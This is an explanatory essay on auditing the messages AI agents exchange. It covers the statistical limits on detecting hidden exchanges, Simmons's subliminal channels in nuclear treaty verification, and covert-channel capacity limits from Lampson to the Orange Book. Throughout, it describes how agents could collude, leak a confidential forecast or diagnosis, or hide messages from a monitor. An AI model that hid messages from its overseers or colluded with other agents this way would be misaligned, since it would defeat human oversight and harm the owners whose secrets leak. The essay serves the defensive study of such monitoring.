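# Transcript auditing and hidden communication between AI agents

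## What a transcript audit is and what it would have to show

Transcript auditing means recording the messages that AI agents exchange and having a person or a program check them for signs of misconduct. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and exchanges messages with other systems. When agents have different owners, the written record is the obvious thing to check, because neither owner can look inside the other's agent but both owners, and any outsider they appoint, can read the messages.

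Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that Walmart uses agents built on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also ran 9,840 negotiations between LLM agents on a standard economics problem, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargains with a seller over quantity and payment. Suppose an auditor reads the log of one such purchase between two companies. It contains about three rounds of offers, some reasons and an agreement, and the buyer's agent never mentions its demand forecast. The auditor has to decide whether this log shows that the agents said nothing else to each other.

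The worry is that agents could have hidden exchanges, in which they pass information inside messages that look like ordinary work. An intruder who controls a buyer's agent could use one to give the seller the forecast, and the agents of two competing suppliers could use one to agree on a common price.

### What the auditor reads and what it may know

A transcript is the record of the messages agents exchanged, sometimes with their actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's engineering guidance uses the word for the complete record of a test run, including tool calls and intermediate results, and distinguishes it from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The complete record suits a developer testing its own agent, but companies usually share less with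 each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard for communication between agents from different vendors, lets agents work together without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. Each company's record of its own agent's reasoning stays private unless the company shares it.

A protocol is a set of rules for who may send what to whom, and in what form. The Agent2Agent protocol covers, for example, how agents discover each other's capabilities and whether they exchange text, files or structured data. Two agents exchanging text can follow the protocol fully and still choose their words freely.

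An agent's private context is the instructions and data that it has and its counterpart does not. In *Project Deal* (2026), for example, Anthropic let Claude agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee first gave a short interview about what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers went into separate standing instructions for each agent, and no human intervened once trading began.

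The last piece is the model description, which specifies the model and its settings in enough detail to compute how probable each next message is, given any context and any conversation so far. An auditor who has this description, the protocol and the private contexts could in principle work out how often honest agents would produce any given transcript. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" only for a prescribed baseline, and points out that ordinary messages about the task may already reveal private information. For example, a buyer that orders a large quantity tells the seller something about demand.

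### Finding, deterring and certifying

An audit can be used to find misconduct, deter it or certify its absence. Finding misconduct requires the least evidence, because a single bad transcript is enough. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, explains in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that its tests generate thousands of transcripts, and that the pass rates it usually reports can hide important details when used alone. Reading the transcripts recovers some of those details.

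Programs can also do this reading. The auditor in *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) is an LLM that takes no part in the conversation. After every turn, it receives the dialogue so far and the true value of a secret that one agent should protect. It raises a flag if the text unambiguously implies the secret, or if an estimate of the secret is correct and the estimate's score passes a threshold. The design aims for few false alarms, few misses and little delay, and the auditor raised no false alarms on any of the benchmarks. However, it had the considerable advantage of knowing the secret. Much of its work was also checking what the text means, and in a hidden exchange that meaning is innocent.

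Deterrence works through the expectation of being caught. An auditor who reads one log in fifty may deter a company that has a large contract to lose, even though the auditor would miss most misconduct. But deterrence requires someone who responds to incentives, and the penalty falls on the agent's owner. If the agent passes information without its owner's knowledge, the threat can only work indirectly, by making the owner more careful about which agent to deploy.

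Certifying a transcript means establishing that no hidden exchange took place, not just failing to find one. An empty search supports that conclusion only to the extent that a hidden exchange would have left something to find. Certification is difficult in principle, not only because searching takes effort. Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that an auditor who knows the models, the protocol and the private contexts, but observes only the transcript, cannot rule out a hidden conversation. Their paper is listed in the *Accepted Papers* (2026) of FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science.

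### Why ordinary language leaves room

A hidden exchange needs some freedom in the visible messages. If the task allowed only one correct message at every step, any departure would stand out. Negotiation in ordinary language allows many acceptable messages. The agents in Project Deal closed 186 deals with no fixed negotiation protocol, and one of them, at its owner's request, bargained throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In one run this agent bought a broken folding bike for $65. In another run, with a weaker model acting for the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. An auditor reading either log would have had no reason to object to the price or the persona.

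Entropy measures this freedom. It is the amount of unpredictability in a message, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a message takes its possible forms with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An agent might accept an offer by writing "Agreed", "We accept", "That works for us" or "Deal". If all four are equally likely, the entropy of its choice is 2 bits. If the agent writes "Agreed" 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If it always writes "Agreed", the entropy is zero.

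A message cannot convey more information, on average, than its entropy. A hundred acceptances with 2 bits of entropy each could therefore carry at most 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of plain text. If the acceptances were all identical, their wording could carry no information. High entropy allows for hidden information but is no evidence that anyone has sent any.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of written English by having people guess the next character of a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with four language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If a model gives the actual next token probability p, that token counts for −log₂ p bits, and the average over all tokens is an upper bound on the entropy. In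 web text, the average kept falling as the models were given more preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters, and a growing share of tokens became almost certain. Poems remained harder to predict than web pages or encyclopaedia articles.

This partly helps the auditor. A long conversation narrows what an agent would plausibly write next, so an odd choice late in a negotiation should be easier to notice than the same choice in the opening line. But some unpredictability remained, and it adds up over thousands of tokens. Scheibner and colleagues did not study negotiations between agents, where the figure will depend on the model, its settings and the task.

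### How well the best test can do

Whether an auditor can notice that agents have used this room depends on how far their transcripts differ, statistically, from honest ones. Write P for the distribution of honest transcripts and Q for the distribution of transcripts with a hidden exchange. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of transcripts:

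TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

A can be any set of transcripts the auditor might flag, and the sum is over all possible transcripts x. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose a whole transcript consists of one of three sentences. Honest agents produce them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while agents who have a hidden exchange produce them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The auditor's best policy is to flag the third sentence, the only one more common among agents who have a hidden exchange. This catches 30% of transcripts with a hidden exchange and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones.

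Now let the auditor face one transcript that is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. A test that flags the set A is right when a dishonest transcript falls inside A or an honest one falls outside it, so its chance of success is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A)).

The bracket on the right is at most TV, and the best choice of A makes it equal to TV. The best possible test therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 + TV/2, which is 55% in the example. Equivalently, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 1 − TV. Statisticians call this Le Cam's lemma, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to the detection of AI-generated images.

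An auditor who scores transcripts instead of sorting them into two groups needs a different measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. TV also limits AUROC. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), no detector's AUROC can exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, and a detector can reach that limit for some pairs of distributions. The paper is about telling machine-written text from human text, but the inequality holds for any two distributions.

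| TV between honest and dishonest transcripts | Best success at even odds | Smallest sum of false-alarm and miss rates | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.9 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.875 |

At a total variation distance (TV) of zero, the auditor can do no better than chance. As Pandey and colleagues observe, every test behaves identically on two senders that produce the same distribution of messages. At a TV of 0.1, the auditor can do only slightly better. Similarly, *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) notes that when TV is very small, even the most effective detector of machine-written text may barely improve on a random classifier.

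These limits apply to an auditor with unlimited computing power. A real auditor may do worse, because two distributions can differ greatly even when no feasible test can detect the difference. Cryptographers call two kinds of transcript indistinguishable when no feasible test separates them noticeably better than guessing.

TV also limits deterrence. Suppose a company pays a penalty L whenever the auditor flags its transcript. Honest companies are sometimes flagged too, so misconduct raises the expected penalty by only L times the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. That difference is at most TV. With a TV of 0.1 and a penalty of $1 million, the penalty can deter only misconduct that gains the company less than $100,000. With a TV of zero, no penalty deters misconduct, because behaving honestly does not lower the chance of a flag. Deterrence can be stronger if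 an investigation follows each flag and clears innocent companies, but it then depends on evidence from outside the transcript.

More independent samples help the auditor if the two distributions differ at all. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the argument. If the total variation distance between the distributions is δ for a single sample, some set of texts is more likely by δ under one than under the other. The auditor counts how many of n independent samples fall in that set. Whichever distribution the samples come from, the chance that the count points to the wrong one is at most e^(−nδ²/2). At δ = 0.1, a thousand samples bring the chance of each error below 1%.

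The calculation assumes that either all thousand transcripts are honest or all are dishonest. If the agents hide something in only one conversation in a thousand, the average difference per conversation drops from 0.1 to 0.0001. The same bound then requires about a billion conversations, and no number is enough if δ = 0.

### Rare events and false alarms

Hidden exchanges are presumably rare, although the mathematics assumes even odds for convenience. The rarer they are, the larger the share of flags that are false. If 10 out of 10,000 conversations contain a hidden exchange, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will flag 9 conversations correctly and about 100 wrongly, so only about one flag in twelve is correct.

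This is an excellent detector by the standards of the previous table. If half the transcripts contained misconduct, it would be right 94.5% of the time, and such a detector is possible only if TV is at least 0.89. AUROC would not reveal the problem, because it does not depend on how common misconduct is. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the auditor would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%.

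The detector in this example is useful for finding misconduct, since it reduces 10,000 conversations to 109 that people can examine closely. But an audit can't use it to certify the other 9,891 or so as clean, because one of them still contains a hidden exchange. The risk in any one unflagged conversation has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 10,000, which may satisfy an insurer. However, the 90% catch rate must be measured on hidden exchanges that someone already knows about, and agents that hide things in another way may escape far more often.

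### Reading messages and changing them

All of this concerns a passive auditor, a person or program that reads transcripts but does not alter, delay or block messages. It must take the distributions P and Q as the agents produce them. A mediator sits between the agents and may rewrite, restrict or block their messages, so it can reduce the freedom they need to communicate secretly. Pandey and colleagues therefore separate what passive auditing can certify from what restricting communication can enforce.

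Restricting what agents can say has a drawback, because wording affects the outcome of a negotiation. When Liang and Xu limited their agents to numeric offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while the split shifted in favour of the seller for two of Google's Gemini models. A company that agrees to such a rule to prevent hidden exchanges may also get a different deal.

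## A nuclear treaty's authenticated messages and the prisoners' problem

Cryptographers encountered this problem decades before AI agents existed, in American work on verifying nuclear treaties. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, realised that a Soviet sensor could hide a secret for Moscow in an accurate report about an American missile silo, even if the Americans could read the whole message.

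### What each side needed

In the early 1970s, Sandia designed seismic stations to stand on Soviet soil and check compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. As Simmons explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read all the data so that the US could not use the stations to send home more than the agreed measurements. The US, as monitor, had to be sure that the host had not forged or altered the data.

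Encrypting the data would have protected the monitor but left the host unable to read it. In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its data openly and append a short authenticator, a string computed from the data with a secret key. If anyone changed the data without knowing the key, the authenticator would almost certainly no longer match. However, the host could not interpret the authenticator until the US released the key, so it had to trust each transmission until then.

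Public-key cryptography, which uses one key to create a message and a different one to read it, removed this delay. The host could hold the reading key from the start, then decrypt and check each message before forwarding it. It still could not forge a message, because it did not have the other key.

### The missile shell game

The US was the host in the case that exposed the flaw. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) says that in 1978 the US was considering a way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan described in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, giant trucks would move 100 missiles around the field at random, and observers would not be able to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviet Union would therefore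 have to hit all 1,000 silos to destroy the missiles in a first strike.

Each silo would contain a Soviet sensor package that detected whether a missile was present, signed the one-bit result and sent it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If more than 100 sensor packages reported a missile, the US would have broken the agreement.

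Klaus Schmeh recounts in *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (ScienceBlogs, 2018) that experts had already approved this protocol when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons saw that the Soviet-built cryptographic module could encode extra information in its answers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, agreed that this would work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The US never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its high cost rather than the flaw.

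Schmeh links the limit of 100 Minuteman missiles to SALT II, the arms agreement of 1979, but one of his readers doubted that SALT II required any such reduction. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, a later missile. That would be understandable, since the MX's planners also considered multiple shelters, with viewing ports in the roofs for arms-control checks, as DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* describes. These doubts don't affect the number of bits needed to name a silo, which depends only on Simmons's own figure of 1,000 silos.

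### Ten bits per silo

A label of b bits can distinguish 2^b silos. Nine bits are too few for 1,000 silos, because 2⁹ = 512, but ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ten bits hidden in a report would therefore let Moscow identify which silo the report came from.

This would have ruined the plan. Without hidden information, a strike on 100 randomly chosen silos would destroy ten missiles on average. With ten hidden bits in each report, an attacker could aim the same strike at all 100 missiles. Nine bits would narrow each missile's location to at most two silos, so 200 targets would cover every missile. Eight bits would require up to 400 targets, and seven up to 800.

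The first hidden channels that Simmons found could carry only a couple of bits. Two bits would narrow a missile's location to one of 250 silos, which is of little use to an attacker. But if Moscow could link five reports from the same silo, and the missile had not moved between them, two new bits in each report would add up to ten. By 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in a single signature.

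### Why reading the messages did not help

Knowing the format, holding the public key and checking every report would not have been enough for the Americans to rule out a hidden message. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows why with a one-bit example. Suppose that every report has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts the one that arrives, finds the agreed report and concludes that nothing is hidden in it, which Simmons remarks is technically true. But the receiver also notices which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. If there were 1,024 valid forms, the choice among them could identify a silo.

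Publishing the method would at best have revealed that several valid forms existed, without explaining why the sensor sent a particular one. The host could not list the valid forms itself either, because anyone who can create valid messages can also forge them, and the protocol had to prevent that. The monitor's protection against forgery therefore made it harder for the host to check the messages.

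Simmons called this a subliminal channel because it is in plain view but the host cannot detect it. He showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. In the previous section's terms, reports with and without a hidden message can be indistinguishable.

### The prisoners and the warden

The treaty work was classified at first. Simmons presented the problem to other cryptographers in 1983 as a story about two prisoners, and published it the following year. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call the story a ruse to get academics to pay attention to the treaty problem.

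Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letters carried by the warden's agents. The warden reads every letter and lets it through if the contents are completely open to him and seem harmless. He allows the letters because he hopes to trick one of the prisoners with a forged or altered one. The prisoners know this, so they insist on authenticating what they write. Pierson and Robertson (2015) explain in *Authentication Without Secrets* that the authenticating information must be cryptographically bound to its letter, or the warden could strip it off and attach it to a letter of his own. The warden agrees to these conditions, and the authentication gives the prisoners a place to hide their plan.

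| | Treaty | Prison | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Soviet sensor in an American silo | One prisoner | One company's agent |
| Receiver | Moscow | The other prisoner | Another company's agent |
| Reader | The US, as host | The warden | The auditor |
| Visible message | "Missile" or "no missile", with a signature | A harmless letter, with proof of who wrote it | Offers, reasons and acceptances |
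| Possible hidden message | The silo's location | An escape plan | A confidential demand forecast |

The warden has more power than a passive auditor because he can also stop or change letters. In an example from Anderson and Petitcolas, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased. The exact word evidently mattered to the recipient, which the censor would have had no reason to suspect from only reading the telegram.

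### A free choice among valid messages

The general cause is that a sender who has several equally valid messages can choose among them for a reason that the reader cannot check. The entropy formula from the previous section makes this precise. Let C be the content that the reader checks and M the complete message, including its signature and exact wording. Since M determines C, the entropy of the message splits into two parts:

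H(M) = H(C) + H(M | C).

The second term is the unpredictability that remains once the content is known. If N valid messages express the same content and are equally likely, this term equals log₂ N. In the treaty case, one report in ten was "missile", so the content had an entropy of about 0.47 bits. With 1,024 equally likely forms for each content, the choice of form would have added 10 bits, about twenty times as much.

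Authentication leaves room for hidden messages because it requires redundant bits, which the content does not need. Simmons gives the example of a 48-bit report followed by 16 zeros, with all 64 bits encrypted together. A forger who sends a random string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the 16 zeros after decryption. If each report has two valid encrypted forms, the choice between them can hide one bit, but twice as many strings pass the check and the forger's chance doubles to 1 in 32,768. Hiding ten bits this way would raise it to 1 in 64. In this design, each bit the monitor hides removes one bit of protection against forgery.

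Digital signatures made it possible to hide a message without making forgery any easier. In the two schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message was three times as long as its content. The content needed only a third of that length and authentication another third, so the remaining third could carry a hidden message as long as the visible one. One of these schemes soon turned out to be insecure, but Simmons expected the same principle to apply to digital signatures in general.

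This also matters outside treaties. Anderson points out in his chapter that the authority issuing a digital passport could hide the holder's HIV status or a criminal conviction in the signature. The holder could read every printed and stored field and find nothing wrong.

### Leaving one valid message

If the difficulty comes from having several valid messages for the same content, the remedy is to allow only one, which makes H(M | C) zero. Anderson recommends a completely deterministic signature scheme, in which the content and the key determine the signature.

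The host's own test must enforce this rule by rejecting every form but one, because the host could not check the sender's promise to always use the same form. The sensor could still fail to send a report, but the host would notice. Later protocols apply the same remedy to longer exchanges by placing a mediator between the parties.

The superpowers eventually chose a different solution for another missile treaty, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*. The Soviet side could name 20 silos, and the US would uncover them for Soviet satellites to inspect. This required no foreign device or signed message, but a sample gives a less certain count. Inspecting 20 of the 1,000 silos would reveal two missiles on average if the US had the permitted 100, and four if it had 200. If the Soviets raised the alarm at four or more, they would wrongly accuse an honest host about 13% of the time and miss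 a force of 200 about 41% of the time. Repeated inspections would reduce both error rates.

### From silos to AI agents

Like the American host, an auditor of AI agents can read every message and know exactly how the agents work, yet still be unable to tell why an agent chose one acceptable message over another. Five acceptances with 2 bits of entropy each, as in the previous section's example, can carry 10 bits, which is enough to identify a silo.

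But the treaty was a much easier case. Its messages were short and had a fixed format, and the host already knew what each one should contain, because it knew where its own missiles were. Each report had only one valid form, so the sensor could not vary it. An auditor can standardise the wording of a negotiation in the same way, but does not know the correct price. The two prices of the broken bike in Project Deal, $38 and $65, span 28 whole-dollar amounts, so a single offer in that range could carry up to 4.8 bits even if its wording were fixed. Removing this freedom as well would require a rule that determines the price, which would leave the agents little to negotiate.

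Everyone also knew which secret the Soviet Union wanted, and it took ten bits to identify a silo, so the Americans could judge how much hidden capacity was too much. But an auditor of a business negotiation may not know which of a company's secrets matters to the other side, and some valuable secrets take only one bit to reveal, such as whether a supplier will lower its price tomorrow.

The US could also reject the design before anyone installed a sensor. It didn't have to catch the Soviet Union hiding anything, because it could assume that its rival would exploit any available channel. A company can likewise refuse a protocol that gives its counterpart's agent too much freedom, but an auditor who receives the log afterwards can't.

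In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons presumes that both host and monitor are deceitful and links their separate authentication systems in a chain, so that each side needs to trust only the part it contributed. This relies on each state being able to trust its own equipment, whereas a company may not be able to trust its own AI agent.

An auditor cannot rely on the lack of a shared secret to prevent hidden messages. Agents of two unrelated companies may never have shared one, unlike the prisoners, who had a chance to agree on a secret before their arrest, and the Soviet Union, which could program its sensors in advance. But Anderson and Petitcolas showed that parties can hide messages using public keys, without agreeing on a secret key beforehand, and that this can sometimes work even when the warden alters what they send.

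## Lampson's confined program and limits on leakage

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), by Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, asks how a customer on a shared computer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passes none of the data to the program's owner. Lampson advised removing every channel the program could use or, where that is impractical, limiting how much the channel can carry. The second option matters for AI agents because a negotiation always leaves them some choices that could carry information.

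### The service and its bill

Lampson called the program a service. Its owner must not see the customer's data but has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service could leak some of the data by encoding it in the amount. Suppose the usual charge is about $100 and the customer can only tell whether a bill is roughly right. If any amount from $95.00 to $105.00 looks plausible, the service can choose among 1,001 amounts, so each bill can carry almost 10 bits. Twelve monthly bills could carry about 120 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that reducing it to zero would take more far-reaching measures.

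Lampson also explained why leaks are harder to deal with than bad work. If a service calculates wrongly, the customer can use the incorrect results to support a claim for compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

The bill was one of seven possible leaks on Lampson's list. A service could also store the data until its owner called it, write the data to a file, or vary its load on the computer so that another program could detect the machine slowing down. The last method is noisy, but a suitable code can get the information through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the machine, though transmission may be slow.

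Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. He called the bill a legitimate channel. Later definitions include any channel that a program can exploit to pass on information against the system's rules. Messages between two negotiating agents are a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, so a defender can't simply close it.

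### Removing a channel or narrowing it

The safest rule would forbid the service to call any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. For channels that must stay open, he proposed that the customer determine everything sent through them. The customer would calculate the bill from the service's published prices, and the service could only accept or reject the job. Businesses already do this with purchase orders, and a trusted intermediary could do the calculation for the customer. The amount would then carry nothing that the service had chosen. But if the service saw the data before deciding whether to accept, its decision could still leak one bit. A canonical interface applies the same idea to agents by using a fixed format that reduces every message to the content the task needs.

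The load on the machine is harder to control. The operating system would have to make the service behave as the customer specified, for example by slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Because this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity. He also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

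### The Orange Book's thresholds

In 1985, the US Department of Defense turned this advice into requirements for computers that handle classified data. Its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1. From class B2 upwards, developers had to search thoroughly for covert storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read. They also had to measure or estimate each channel's capacity. From class B3, they had to look for timing channels too, in which one program affects how quickly another gets a response. The system had to be able to log events that could be used to exploit the known storage channels.

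The Orange Book section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three thresholds. The last two columns below convert them to totals for a day of continuous use, at 8 bits per character.

| Capacity | Advice in the guideline | Bits per day | Characters per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Above this, capacity is "high", and a system with classified data should not have such a channel | 8,640,000 | 1,080,000 |
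| 1 bit per second | Below this, a channel is acceptable in most settings | 86,400 | 10,800 |
| 0.1 bits per second | Above this, the system should be able to log the channel's use wherever possible | 8,640 | 1,080 |

The highest threshold was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The middle one allowed for the fact that some slow channels were so deeply embedded in the design that removing them would have been very expensive. Neither threshold takes into account how valuable the secret is. The guideline would let a system leave a channel of 0.1 bits per second unlogged, but such a channel could transmit a 128-bit encryption key in about 21 minutes.

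Logging was meant for channels that were impractical to remove. It can detect the use of a channel that requires unusual behaviour, such as repeatedly filling and emptying a disk. Even then, the log may not reveal what the program sent, because the program can encrypt the data first. Two agents that communicate through their choice of ordinary phrases need not behave unusually, so logging may not detect them.

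The US standards agency NIST no longer prescribes a numerical limit on the capacity of covert channels. Under *SC-31*, a control in NIST's security catalogue, an organisation looks for covert channels and estimates their capacity. An optional addition to the control is to reduce that capacity to a value the organisation chooses. None of NIST's standard sets of controls, including the one for high-impact systems, contains SC-31.

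Some designers of AI agents have returned to the same approach. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that still has several covert channels. An agent could pass information through the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, its choice among legitimate summaries, or whether it makes a request at all. The proposed countermeasures include sending requests in fixed time windows, padding outputs to a fixed size, and requiring templates for sensitive work. They are meant to leave only slow channels that can be modeled and monitored.

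### The cost of narrowing a channel, and short secrets

Reducing capacity usually makes the system less useful, according to the guideline. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give an example from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In a shared database, an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. A user with access to secrets can therefore send a bit to a user without access by accepting or rejecting an update. The system can disguise the signal by making users reject some updates at random. With 15 users who each reject 10% of updates, the formulas give a capacity of about 0.15 bits per attempt instead of 1 bit. But an honest user then needs an average of about five attempts to get an update through.

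Moskowitz and Kang also showed that low capacity doesn't guarantee safety. They described a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Capacity is a long-run average rate, and this channel's average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer. But if the first bit takes one second, the channel can send four bits without error in 15 seconds. Ten bits, enough to identify one of the 1,000 missile silos, would take 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

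They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to go with capacity. A security policy should also specify how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. This would protect a short secret better than a limit on the average rate, but someone must first decide how short the most damaging secret is.

### When the sender chooses the secret

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that AI agents make this decision much more important. An ordinary program that leaks won't single out the most damaging part of a customer's record unless someone programmed it to. An agent that can reason about its receiver may work out which fact would do the most harm and send only that fact through the channel.

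The receiver also has to know which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt's explanation relies on Schelling points, which are choices that people expect each other to make even when they can't communicate. If both agents know that a lender cares most about whether a borrower will default, they may settle on that question without exchanging messages. The channel then has to carry only the answer, which may take a single bit.

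A limit on leakage is still a valid limit on leakage, but it may no longer say much about harm. According to Schroeder de Witt, it supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver don't have enough shared knowledge, or other means of coordinating, to settle on a harmful fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

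Entropy here measures the receiver's uncertainty about the fact before any message arrives.

### From a database to a diagnosis

In the first case, an agent handles a company's customer database, which takes up a billion bits after compression. A competitor wants the whole database, and each record is worth about the same. The agent may be strategic and may know exactly what the competitor wants, so the first two conditions can fail. But at 0.1 bits per second, a year of continuous leakage would transmit only about 0.3% of the database, so the capacity limit is enough to prevent most of the harm. Schroeder de Witt accepts this for cases where the harm is spread over many bits.

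Suppose a clinic's agent arranges appointments with an employer's agent and must not reveal whether a particular employee has a certain diagnosis. The employer initially thinks both answers equally likely. If the clinic's agent is trying to help the employer, it is strategic. Both agents can probably guess that the diagnosis is what matters, so the clinic shouldn't count on them failing to coordinate. The only remaining protection is the limit on the channel's capacity, but even at 0.1 bits per second, the one-bit answer takes only ten seconds to send.

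The limit would have to be far lower than the third condition implies. A total capacity of 0.9 bits is below the 1 bit of entropy in this question, but it could still let the employer guess correctly 98.7% of the time. To keep the employer's accuracy at 60% or less, the total could be no more than about 0.03 bits. Schroeder de Witt comes closer to this stricter standard elsewhere in the note, where he writes that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

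This total also has to cover the whole time the secret matters. Spread over a year, 0.03 bits is about a billionth of a bit per second, roughly a hundred million times lower than the Orange Book's lowest threshold. It would be more practical to keep the diagnosis from the agent that arranges appointments, or to limit what the employer's agent can do with the answer.

The table compares these secrets with two others of intermediate size. It assumes a noiseless channel in continuous use.

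| Secret | Size | Time at 100 bits/s | Time at 1 bit/s | Time at 0.1 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one person has a diagnosis | 1 bit | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | 1.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Which of a million patients have a diagnosis, if 1% do | 81,000 bits | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| The customer database | 1 billion bits | 116 days | 32 years | 317 years |

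### What a capacity limit still protects

A slow channel makes it impractical to steal whole databases, large document collections or the source code of a big program, and most companies have a lot of bulk data to protect. This protection doesn't depend on detecting anything. But the defender has to measure the part of the data an attacker would want, not the size of the files. Complete medical records for a million patients might take centuries to leak at 0.1 bits per second, while a list of everyone with one diagnosis would take nine days. If a few customers account for most of a company's profits, their records could also leak long before the rest of the database.

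We can learn something about harm from limits on leakage, even when the sender chooses what to leak. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) measures a leak by how much it improves an attacker's expected gain. The attacker may benefit from guessing the whole secret, part of it or just one property, such as a diagnosis. The idea that the number of bits leaked may not reflect the harm done therefore predates Schroeder de Witt, who acknowledges this work. He adds that the agents themselves may choose the property, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks.

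*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains why the average number of leaked bits can mislead. For example, a system that leaks only about 16 bits on average might reveal an entire 128-bit key to an attacker one time in eight and nothing otherwise. A stricter measure of capacity is based on how much the channel can improve an attacker's chance of guessing the secret. For a channel without randomness, this capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the receiver might see.

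If this stricter capacity is C bits, and G is the attacker's expected gain from the best available guess, then

G after the leak ≤ 2^C × G before the leak.

Alvim and colleagues proved a version of this inequality known as the "miracle" theorem, because it holds for every gain function with values between 0 and 1. Later work extended it to secrets only indirectly related to what the sender transmits. The inequality therefore applies even when a strategic agent chooses the most valuable fact.

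Suppose that exactly one of 100 employees has a diagnosis and a blackmailer can approach only one of them. Without a leak, the blackmailer has a 1% chance of choosing the right person. One leaked bit can raise this to at most 2%, and it takes seven bits to make success certain. But if the blackmailer already suspects one employee and is 50% sure of the diagnosis, one bit can settle the question. Doubling an attacker's chances can be negligible or disastrous, depending on what the attacker already knew.

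The theorem does not bound the victim's losses, which may be much larger than the attacker's gain. It also assumes that a wrong guess never harms the attacker. If approaching the wrong employee would get the blackmailer arrested, the blackmailer might act only because of the leak. To estimate a risk with the inequality, the defender needs to know who might receive the information and what they could do with it.

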